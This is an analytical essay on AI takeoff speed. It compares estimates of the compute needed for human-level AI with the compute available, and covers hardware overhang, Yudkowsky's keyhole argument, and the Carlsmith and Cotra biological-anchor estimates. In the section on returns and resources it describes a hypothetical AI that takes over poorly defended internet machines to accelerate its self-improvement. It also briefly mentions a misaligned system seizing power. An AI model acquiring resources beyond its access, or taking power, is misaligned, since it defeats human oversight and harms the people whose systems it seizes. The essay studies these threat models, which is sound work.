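# The compute needed for human-level AI, the compute available, and the speed of takeoff

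## What the question asks

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence approaches and then passes human ability across the board. Nobody knows whether it would last weeks or decades, and one line of argument ties its length to computing power. The question is whether human-level AI needs far less computing power than a leading developer can get at the time, about as much, or far more, and how fast AI would improve around the human level in each case.

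The computing power needed for human-level AI could be far below, about equal to, or far above what a leading developer has. If the need is a millionth of the supply, only the right software has been missing. Once the developer's researchers find it, they can train the system with a small fraction of their compute, run enormous numbers of copies and start on a much larger system immediately. If need and supply are about equal, the first human-level system takes nearly everything the developer has, leaving little for further progress, and improvement continues at whatever pace new chips and better software allow. If the need is a million times the supply, researchers may know exactly what to build and still have to wait a very long time. The argument is that near equality is improbable, because the need could lie almost anywhere across a huge range.

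### Units and terms

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. Writers often confuse FLOP, a total, with FLOP/s (FLOP per second), a rate. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a full day at that rate. Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, are a useful unit for numbers this large. For example, 10²⁷ FLOP is six orders of magnitude more than 10²¹ FLOP, a factor of one million.

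Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that developers use to produce an AI system. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Inference compute is the compute used to run the system afterwards, and it grows with the number of copies and the hours each copy runs.

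The argument involves two quantities. The requirement is the least compute that would produce human-level AI with the algorithms known at a given time. The supply is the most compute a leading project could obtain for one system at that time.

The words "at a given time" matter because the compute requirement falls as algorithms improve. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI development, cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu. They found that the training compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs, had halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. At that pace, a score that once took 1,000 units of compute takes about one unit seven and a half years later, on the same chips. Some of the gain may come from techniques that help only with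 ImageNet, so the pace for AI in general could well be slower.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, set a new state of the art with less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's use of a smaller model and its focus on post-training, the further training that follows the main run.

Forecasters often include such gains in a single measure, effective compute, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes as combining compute with the quality of AI algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient as they were in the starting year, each physical FLOP counts as ten effective FLOP. Forecasters can treat an algorithmic advance as either a lower requirement or a larger effective supply, but treating it as both would count it twice.

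A hardware overhang is a surplus of computing hardware over what human-level AI needs when someone first finds the software for it. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that in this case, as soon as one powerful system exists, many probably do. If the software instead comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, the first system is very expensive and such systems stay rare.

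People also use "overhang" more loosely. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies it to the years before ChatGPT, when factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and developers could repurpose them for language models. The supply exceeded what chatbots needed, but it is an open question whether there is more compute than human-level AI needs.

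"Human-level AI" is the vaguest term in the question. Epoch AI says the usual definitions leave unclear whether a system has to surpass all humans, the top tenth or the median person. Here the term means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), one of the most detailed models of the subject, defines "cognitive" broadly, to include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak and deciding from second to second how to move the wrench, but not the physical work of turning it.

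Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise as they approach and pass the human level. Davidson measures it as the time between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over 100%. He weights each task by the money that people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The definition also requires enough inference compute. An AI that can do half of all tasks cannot replace the people who do them if the available chips can run only one copy.

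### Date, speed and jumps

Discussions of takeoff tend to conflate three questions: when human-level AI arrives, how fast capabilities rise around that time, and whether that rise includes a discontinuity, meaning a sharp jump away from the earlier trend.

The arrival date of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff can vary separately, though they influence each other. Human-level AI might arrive late and then race ahead within months, or arrive early after long, visible progress. Davidson points out that, for a fixed training requirement, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because half-capable systems have little time to speed up AI research. In a slow takeoff they have years to do so, which brings human-level AI closer.

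The compute argument is mainly about the speed of takeoff. If human-level AI needs far less compute than is available, its arrival date remains very uncertain, since researchers might find the algorithm next year or in fifty years. If it needs far more, the argument also constrains the date, because human-level AI can't arrive until there are more chips or better algorithms.

The speed of takeoff is also distinct from whether progress comes in jumps. A sudden leap in some ability far below the human level, for instance in machine translation, need not make takeoff faster, and continuous progress can be extremely fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the summary of his report, Davidson considers only scenarios of continuous progress and still puts about 15% on takeoff lasting less than one year and about 60% on less than five. Scott Alexander used to call this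 view "slow takeoff" but later took that back. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but very fast. So evidence that AI has improved smoothly up to now does not by itself show that takeoff will be slow.

The speed of takeoff matters because a fast one leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which it is too late to act. Safety researchers also get less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Davidson adds that the technology would have less time to spread, so a single company or state would be more likely to gain a decisive lead.

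### Capabilities and their effects

AI's capabilities and its impact on the world may grow at different speeds. Davidson calls the first "capabilities takeoff" and the second "impact takeoff", and he expects a fast capabilities takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely but not certain. If regulation, safety worries and slow adoption keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, its impact grows slowly even though its capabilities grew quickly. Impact can also grow quickly after capabilities have grown slowly. In his extreme case, regulators block nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force.

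The impact of AI can be measured by economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Under this definition, a slow takeoff gives the world several years of large economic change before overwhelming change begins. Davidson generalises this by dividing each doubling time of world output by the next one. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. By his calculation from historical data, every doubling since 1913 has had a ratio below 2. He also uses a cruder but easier-to-picture measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

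Economic output is a poor measure of capability, though. Building a house takes materials and machines, which cleverness can't entirely replace. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Economic signs may also appear long after dangerous capabilities do. The argument from computing power is about capabilities. It compares the computing power a system needs with the amount a developer can supply, and it doesn't cover whether hospitals or law firms then adopt the system.

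### How much compute there is now

Published estimates of the largest training runs give a first idea of how much compute is available. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3. The largest training run Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times as much as GPT-4's.

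Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is what 100,000 of these chips deliver in a little over 100 days. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These estimates rest largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague.

When a model's maker discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of two or even five times hardly matters for this question, because the compute needed for human-level AI might be many orders of magnitude more or less than the compute available.

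There are only informal guesses of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP, and later lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. A comment under his post assumes that 200,000 H100 chips or their equivalent ran for three months at 40% of their peak rate, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov uses the same figure in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* for a frontier model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5". The agreement is weak confirmation, since all these guesses are inferred from the hardware that Anthropic probably had. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model by Forecasting AI Futures, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

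GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was the company's first to be trained on more than 100,000 chips, according to its president, Greg Brockman (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). We can't calculate the training FLOP from this count without knowing how long the run lasted and what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

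The argument also counts as supply all the compute a project could obtain, which is more than any training run has used so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that over the year it split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute.

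The largest data centre listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If its owner used the whole site for one three-month training run, at the 40% of peak speed assumed above, the run would use a little under 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly twenty times the training compute of Grok 4. No developer is known to have done this, and a run that large might hit other limits, such as a shortage of training data. A reasonable estimate of the supply in 2026 is therefore between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

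If supply is roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a requirement of one millionth of supply would be 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. A single H100 could do that much computation in about three weeks at the average rate implied by the Grok 4 estimate. A requirement of a million times supply would be 10³³ FLOP, or two million training runs the size of Grok 4's. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that would cost nearly a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual economic output.

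## The argument that a near match is unlikely

The argument from computing power to takeoff speed has five steps:

1. The requirement is uncertain over many orders of magnitude.
2. At any given time, supply covers only a small part of that range.
3. So the requirement is unlikely to be close to supply.
4. If the requirement is far below supply, takeoff is very fast.
5. If the requirement is far above supply, progress is slow.

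If all five hold, takeoff at a moderate pace is improbable.

This is a reconstruction, because people who use the argument rarely write out every step. The clearest published statement of the version about compute is a forum comment of a few sentences. The commenter supposes that a general theory of intelligence exists and scales well. Then either the world already has a hardware overhang, and capabilities explode even if the AI never improves itself, or the AI needs an expensive supercomputer to run, and takeoff is slow. The commenter thinks it unlikely that the available compute is just enough for human-level intelligence, but gives no numbers.

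The supercomputer case is an odd example of a shortage, though, because if somebody can afford the machine, the compute required is already close to the compute available. If it were far above that, nobody could run the system.

### Why a mismatch would matter

Even sceptics accept some uncertainty about how much compute human-level AI needs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper, treats the requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as unknown. AGI is roughly what this report calls human-level AI. The paper notes that evolution has pushed brains hard towards efficiency, which suggests a high requirement, but also that engineers already have efficient algorithms for some tasks that take up much of the brain, such as vision.

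In the most extreme case where human-level AI needs far less compute than is available, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. Steven Byrnes calls this "brain in a box in a basement" in *Foom & Doom 1*, and still defends a view of this kind.

Davidson's continuous model, which he also uses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, has no such leap. In such a model, the lower the compute requirement, the faster takeoff should be, with no sharp line between fast and moderate cases.

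The evidence that a shortage of compute slows progress is indirect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task that AI agents fail half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In the paper's model, task length depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, so a shortage slows progress through both. The researchers checked the link between training compute and task length within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

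They then used OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth than before. With those forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative, and a four-year delay is far shorter than the delay a millionfold shortfall would cause. They also assume no software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software on the chips it already has. With such a loop, a shortage of new chips might matter much less.

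### The probability of a match

Suppose the requirement lies somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10⁴² effective FLOP, and a forecaster has no reason to prefer one part of this range to another. She gives each of the 15 orders of magnitude the same probability, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. Suppose also that the requirement matches supply if the two are within a factor of ten of each other, in either direction. This makes the narrow window two orders of magnitude wide, and the probability of a match at a fixed date is

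2 / 15 ≈ 13%.

For a window *w* orders wide that lies wholly inside a range of *R* orders, the probability is *w/R*.

The forecaster's probability is spread over logarithms for a reason. If she spread it evenly over the FLOP themselves, 90% of it would fall between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴², because nine tenths of the numbers up to 10⁴² lie there. She would then be nearly certain that the requirement was enormous, which would be strange for someone who claims not to know even its rough size.

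The probability of a match doesn't tell us how the other 87% divides between fast takeoff and slow progress. That depends on where supply lies in the range. Take a supply of 10²⁷ physical FLOP, and assume, purely for easy arithmetic, that algorithms have become 1,000 times as efficient since the reference year. Effective supply is then 10³⁰ FLOP and the window runs from 10²⁹ to 10³¹. The forecaster's probabilities are:

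- 2/15, or 13%, for a requirement below the window
- 2/15, or 13%, for a match
- 11/15, or 73%, for a requirement above the window

With these numbers, the argument mostly supports slow progress, and a very fast takeoff is no more likely than a moderate one. If effective supply were only 10²⁷ FLOP, half the window would lie outside the range, so the probability of a match would be 7% and the probability of a requirement far below supply would be zero.

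The argument therefore supports a very fast takeoff only if the range extends well below supply. With an even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴² FLOP and a supply of 10²⁷, the probability that the requirement falls below the window is 5/21, or 24%, compared with 10% for a match and 67% for a requirement above the window. But the bottom of that range is plausible only for algorithms that nobody has found yet, because developers have already trained systems with far more than 10²¹ FLOP and did not get human-level AI.

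Most forecasters also consider some requirements more plausible than others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, for the ratio between the compute AGI needs and the compute a human brain needs. The table compares the probability of a match under the even spread with the probability under a hypothetical bell curve that has 80% of its probability within four orders of magnitude of its peak. It uses windows of three widths, each centred on supply.

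| Where the requirement may lie | Window of 2 orders | Window of 4 orders | Window of 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 15 orders | 13% | 27% | 40% |
| Bell curve, supply four orders below the peak | 11% | 23% | 36% |
| Bell curve, supply at the peak | 25% | 48% | 66% |

A peak in the distribution makes a near match more likely only if the available compute is close to that peak. When the available compute is four orders of magnitude below the peak, the bell curve gives slightly lower probabilities of a near match than the even spread does.

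The width of the window has a large effect on the chance of a match in every row, and the argument doesn't determine it. It can hardly be much narrower than two orders of magnitude, since the estimate of supply for 2026 alone, from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, spans 1.3. It could easily be wider. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, and his model's median time for crossing that gap is three years. If takeoff spans four orders of magnitude, a window of four orders is at least as reasonable as one of two. The chance of a match is then between 23% and 48%, so a match is still less likely than not but would not be surprising.

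### Yudkowsky's keyhole

The idea that AI will probably miss a narrow middle is older than the version about compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for it in his essay "Hard Takeoff", part of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. MIRI published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" is slang for extremely rapid self-improvement by an AI.

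Yudkowsky begins with the difference between earning steady interest and reinvesting it. A constant investment in a bond brings in the same amount each year, so the total grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the investor uses the returns to buy more bonds, growth is proportional to what she already has, *dy/dt = my*, and the total grows exponentially. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but in each case the process making the improvements stayed roughly the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms also changes that process.

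Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to peter out quickly, because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or to keep accelerating. For progress to stay steady at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thinks this is unlikely and calls it the "soft takeoff keyhole."

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the same idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second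 with the same *k*.

A change of less than one per cent thus separates two minutes from a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects a similar split in AI, which he calls "bottleneck or breakthrough", though he warns that he does not mean the reactor as evidence about AI. Some self-improving systems would progress slowly and steadily on the border between the two, but he thinks the border need not be wide and that any system on it would be moving towards the fast side.

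Fermi hit the narrow range, however, because he was aiming for it. His team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out in small steps and checked the instruments after each one. Hitting a small target is improbable only if nobody can steer towards it. Yudkowsky replies that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to steer, while nobody understands as well how adding resources or changing the algorithms improves thinking. Steering may be easier for compute, because developers can buy more chips whenever their systems fall short.

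### Returns and resources

"Hard Takeoff" also contains an argument about hardware, which is the closest precursor to the argument about compute. Yudkowsky wrote that computers had advanced much further than AI theory. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. He suspected that, with the right software, a midsize cluster of computers could think well and much faster than a human, even if its total computing power was lower than the brain's. Whoever found that software would cause a sudden jump.

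An AI might also gain many extra computers at once. Yudkowsky imagines one that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended machines on the internet, or rents a lot of computing power. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, he considers that quite a speedup. Each later improvement to its code also has more effect, because it applies to all the new machines.

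A tenfold speedup shortens fifty years to five, a pace most people would call moderate. The process could finish within months only if the improvements built on one another. So Yudkowsky's example of extra hardware still depends on his belief that self-improvement has high returns.

The essay therefore makes two separate claims, one about how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement, and one about how much hardware is available compared with what the AI needs. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which breaks the takeoff question into linked modules, also treats these separately, with one module for hardware overhang and another for general claims about the nature of intelligence.

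Either claim could be true without the other. If human-level AI needs only a millionth of the available compute but self-improvement has poor returns, the developer can run a huge number of human-level copies within days. That is an abrupt change, but the copies may never become much smarter than people. If the first system needs nearly all of the developer's compute but returns are high, it could still improve quickly through better software alone. Yudkowsky expects large gains of this sort from computing power that the AI already has or can rent, without new chip factories.

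The second case is a problem for the compute argument. If returns are high enough, even a near match leads to a fast takeoff, and we can no longer learn much about its speed by comparing the compute needed with the compute available. The argument works best if returns are modest, so that hardware determines the speed.

Yudkowsky also considers the slow branch possible. An AI that is not yet good at computer science might be unable to reach human level without more computation than any project could afford. Human researchers would then have to keep improving it until it could do computer science about as well as they do.

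### Objections to the keyhole

Readers of "Hard Takeoff" objected at once to the idea of a keyhole. One pointed out that *m* can take any value in the equation *dy/dt = my*. Growth gets steadily faster as *m* rises, and no value of *m* separates fast growth from slow. The essay doesn't estimate *m*, so the commenter thought it presented a false choice.

*Why AI may not foom*, a later post on the same debate, puts numbers into such an equation. Suppose researchers need 80 years to build an AI that is as good at AI research as all of them together. The AI then adds one more year's worth of research per year to a stock of 80. Its software improves exponentially but very slowly, at about 1.3% a year, and takes more than half a century to double in quality.

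The post's model also assumes that twice the hardware makes the AI improve twice as fast. Ten times the hardware would then cut the doubling time to between five and six years, a hundred times to about seven months, and a thousand times to about three weeks. So in this model, the speed is moderate across one or two orders of magnitude of hardware. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that an AI can divide the search for improvements among its computers without any loss. But it shows how a smooth equation can produce moderate speed over a fairly narrow range of hardware.

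Yudkowsky's own defence rests on human timescales, not on any special value of *m*. People care about the range of speeds at which they can follow events and react, and he thinks this range is a small part of what is possible. He compares it to temperature, since most of the universe is far too cold or too hot to live in, and places like Earth are anomalies, though they seem normal to those who live there.

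This answers the objection, but the argument's strength now depends on how wide the range of possible speeds is. Suppose takeoff could last anywhere from an hour to a thousand years, a range of about seven orders of magnitude. The stretch from six months to ten years covers 1.3 of them. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale gives that stretch about 19%, which is low but not negligible. Different endpoints would change this figure.

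Another commenter objected that the claim was too confident. Yudkowsky says in the essay that no mathematics can predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers, because real life will be full of jumps, bottlenecks and insights. The commenter argued that he should therefore admit he doesn't know what will happen, and that he can't allow for a takeoff of an hour or a day while excluding one of six months.

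Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. A forecaster who can't predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go can still estimate the size of the keyhole it would have to pass through to hit Earth, and know that the keyhole is small.

The reply is partly right, since ignorance of the exact path doesn't make every outcome equally likely. But the forecaster needs to know how the possible paths are spread around the keyhole, as well as the keyhole's size. Astronomers can work out the spread for an asteroid from repeated observations. No such observations exist for AI, so the low probability comes from an assumption that the possibilities are spread widely and fairly evenly. The compute argument has the same gap, because uncertainty about the requirement makes a match improbable only if the forecaster's distribution is wide and supply isn't near the distribution's peak.

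The commenter then objected that progress must start on human timescales. For years, humans will do all the work of improving AI, and the AI will then rely on the human economy for a time, for instance to build its parts. If people add and improve its skills one at a time, self-improvement may begin gently and give years or decades of warning. The commenter accepted that things would eventually happen too fast for humans and questioned only the first year or decade.

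This point seems to me stronger than the other two because it gives a reason to expect a moderate pace, while they are only reasons for Yudkowsky to be less sure. His 2013 paper contains a partial answer, which is that an AI can improve its code or rent existing machines without waiting for factories, but how far it could get that way is an open question. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, a commenter expects software to improve the AI by one to three orders of magnitude before slow and expensive hardware changes hold it back. The commenter mainly worries about an improvement of about two orders over 6 to 12 months, rather than four or more in the first few days. These figures are guesses, but they show how someone can accept a strong software loop and still expect takeoff to last for months.

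### Three assumptions

The 13% figure for a match depends on three simplifications. First, it assumes that supply is fixed, but developers buy more and better chips every year, so supply rises through the range and could meet the requirement on the way. Second, it assumes that the requirement is fixed, but better algorithms lower it, either gradually or in one large step. Third, it assumes that human level is a single point on the scale of compute. If AI takes over some kinds of work with a thousandth of the compute others need, takeoff can begin long before supply reaches the full requirement.

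## Estimates of the compute needed

The argument's first premise is that the compute needed for human-level AI could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Nobody has knowingly built human-level AI, so nobody has measured how much compute it needs. Most estimates start from how much computation the human brain does, because the brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence.

Some estimates give the FLOP/s needed to run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and others give the total FLOP needed to train one. The argument about takeoff mostly concerns training, but the compute needed for training depends on the compute needed to run the system, because training means running it over a vast amount of experience.

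The main estimates date from 1998 to 2023. The training runs of 2025 and 2026 have tested some of them.

### Running a brain-like system

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare its work with that of a computer program. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes it as detecting edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

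100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The scaling is the weak step. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The retina also does more than he assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light levels.

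*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. A single H100 can now perform up to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about twenty times Moravec's figure for the brain if one instruction counts as one FLOP. The H100 is expensive, but hardware with the power he thought necessary did arrive roughly when he predicted, and it wasn't enough by itself to produce human-level AI.

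The most thorough study of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He summarized the report in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

Carlsmith puts most weight on an estimate that counts the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so signals cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling how each neuron's inputs determine whether it fires gives the same range, if this takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith guesses that learning also fits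 within this range, and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little.

His second method is a more careful version of Moravec's. The factor for scaling from retina to brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applied to Moravec's retina figure, this range implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, so the retina-based estimates span eight orders of magnitude.

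Carlsmith also tried this with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A program that sorts photographs into categories used 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. In his middle case, he assumes that fully human performance takes 100 times as much compute and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls these inputs "very made-up".

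The third method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work through operations of that kind, so this isn't a strict ceiling. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and gives estimates from about 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith had not checked in detail.

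Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing over 10²¹. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that that many bricks are enough but not how few would do. Steven Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level system.

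### One lifetime of learning

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimates the compute needed to train a system rather than run one. The system is a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but the brain comparisons would probably be similar for either. Her estimate is for training with the algorithms of 2020, including designs that researchers could work out within two to five years of trying. Her "biological anchors" are six different ways of estimating this compute from biology.

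The simplest anchor is what one person's brain does while growing up. Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Then a lifetime of learning takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra adjusts the estimate upwards for three reasons. First, AI systems need far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Second, babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution, for instance about faces or language. Third, human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

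She adjusts the estimate by three orders of magnitude, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". This moves its middle to 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail of higher values.

She then takes into account that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, the makers of AlphaStar could already have trained one, so she sets the probability of any requirement below 10²³ to zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she reduces the probability by smaller amounts as the requirement rises, because companies could have afforded runs of that size but had not yet tried them. The correction removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

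### From a lifetime to all of evolution

The largest anchor is the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra takes 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution and assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, with the average animal having a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the estimate for one human lifetime.

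Between these extremes are three anchors for ordinary neural networks. For these, training compute is roughly

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra assumes that the model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and a model with more parameters needs more data. The middle factor is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for learning to run a company.

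A rough check with one data point per parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. A horizon of one year gives about 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor also assumes horizons of years, but for a model with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra doubted this anchor. She calculated that if it were right, training a system that learns new video games as quickly as people do would have cost about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had managed to build one.

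| Anchor | Comparison | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized model, feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
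| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medians and the medium-horizon weight come from Epoch AI's summary of the report. Cotra gives a combined 80% to the long-horizon anchor and all the anchors that require less compute, and subtracting the weights of those other anchors leaves 15% for the long horizon.

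To combine the anchors, she takes a weighted average of their distributions. For example, the lifetime anchor has a weight of 5% and puts half of its probability below 10²⁸ FLOP, so it adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability that the requirement is below that level. The middle of the combined distribution is near the medium-horizon anchor, between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP. The anchors' medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude, and each anchor's distribution is spread around its median.

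The wide range in the first premise is based on substantial analysis, but the weights are personal judgements. Cotra says that someone could reasonably give the long-horizon anchor and all those requiring less compute a combined weight of one third instead of 80%, or put 25% on a requirement above all the anchors. The width also depends on including the extreme anchors. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) points out that the forecast date barely changes if one keeps only the middle anchor, since the high and low ones cancel out. But the takeoff argument depends more on the spread than on the middle, and dropping the outer anchors would make the spread much narrower.

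### What Cotra revised

Cotra's original median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, partly because she had concluded from Davidson's model that AI would speed up AI research.

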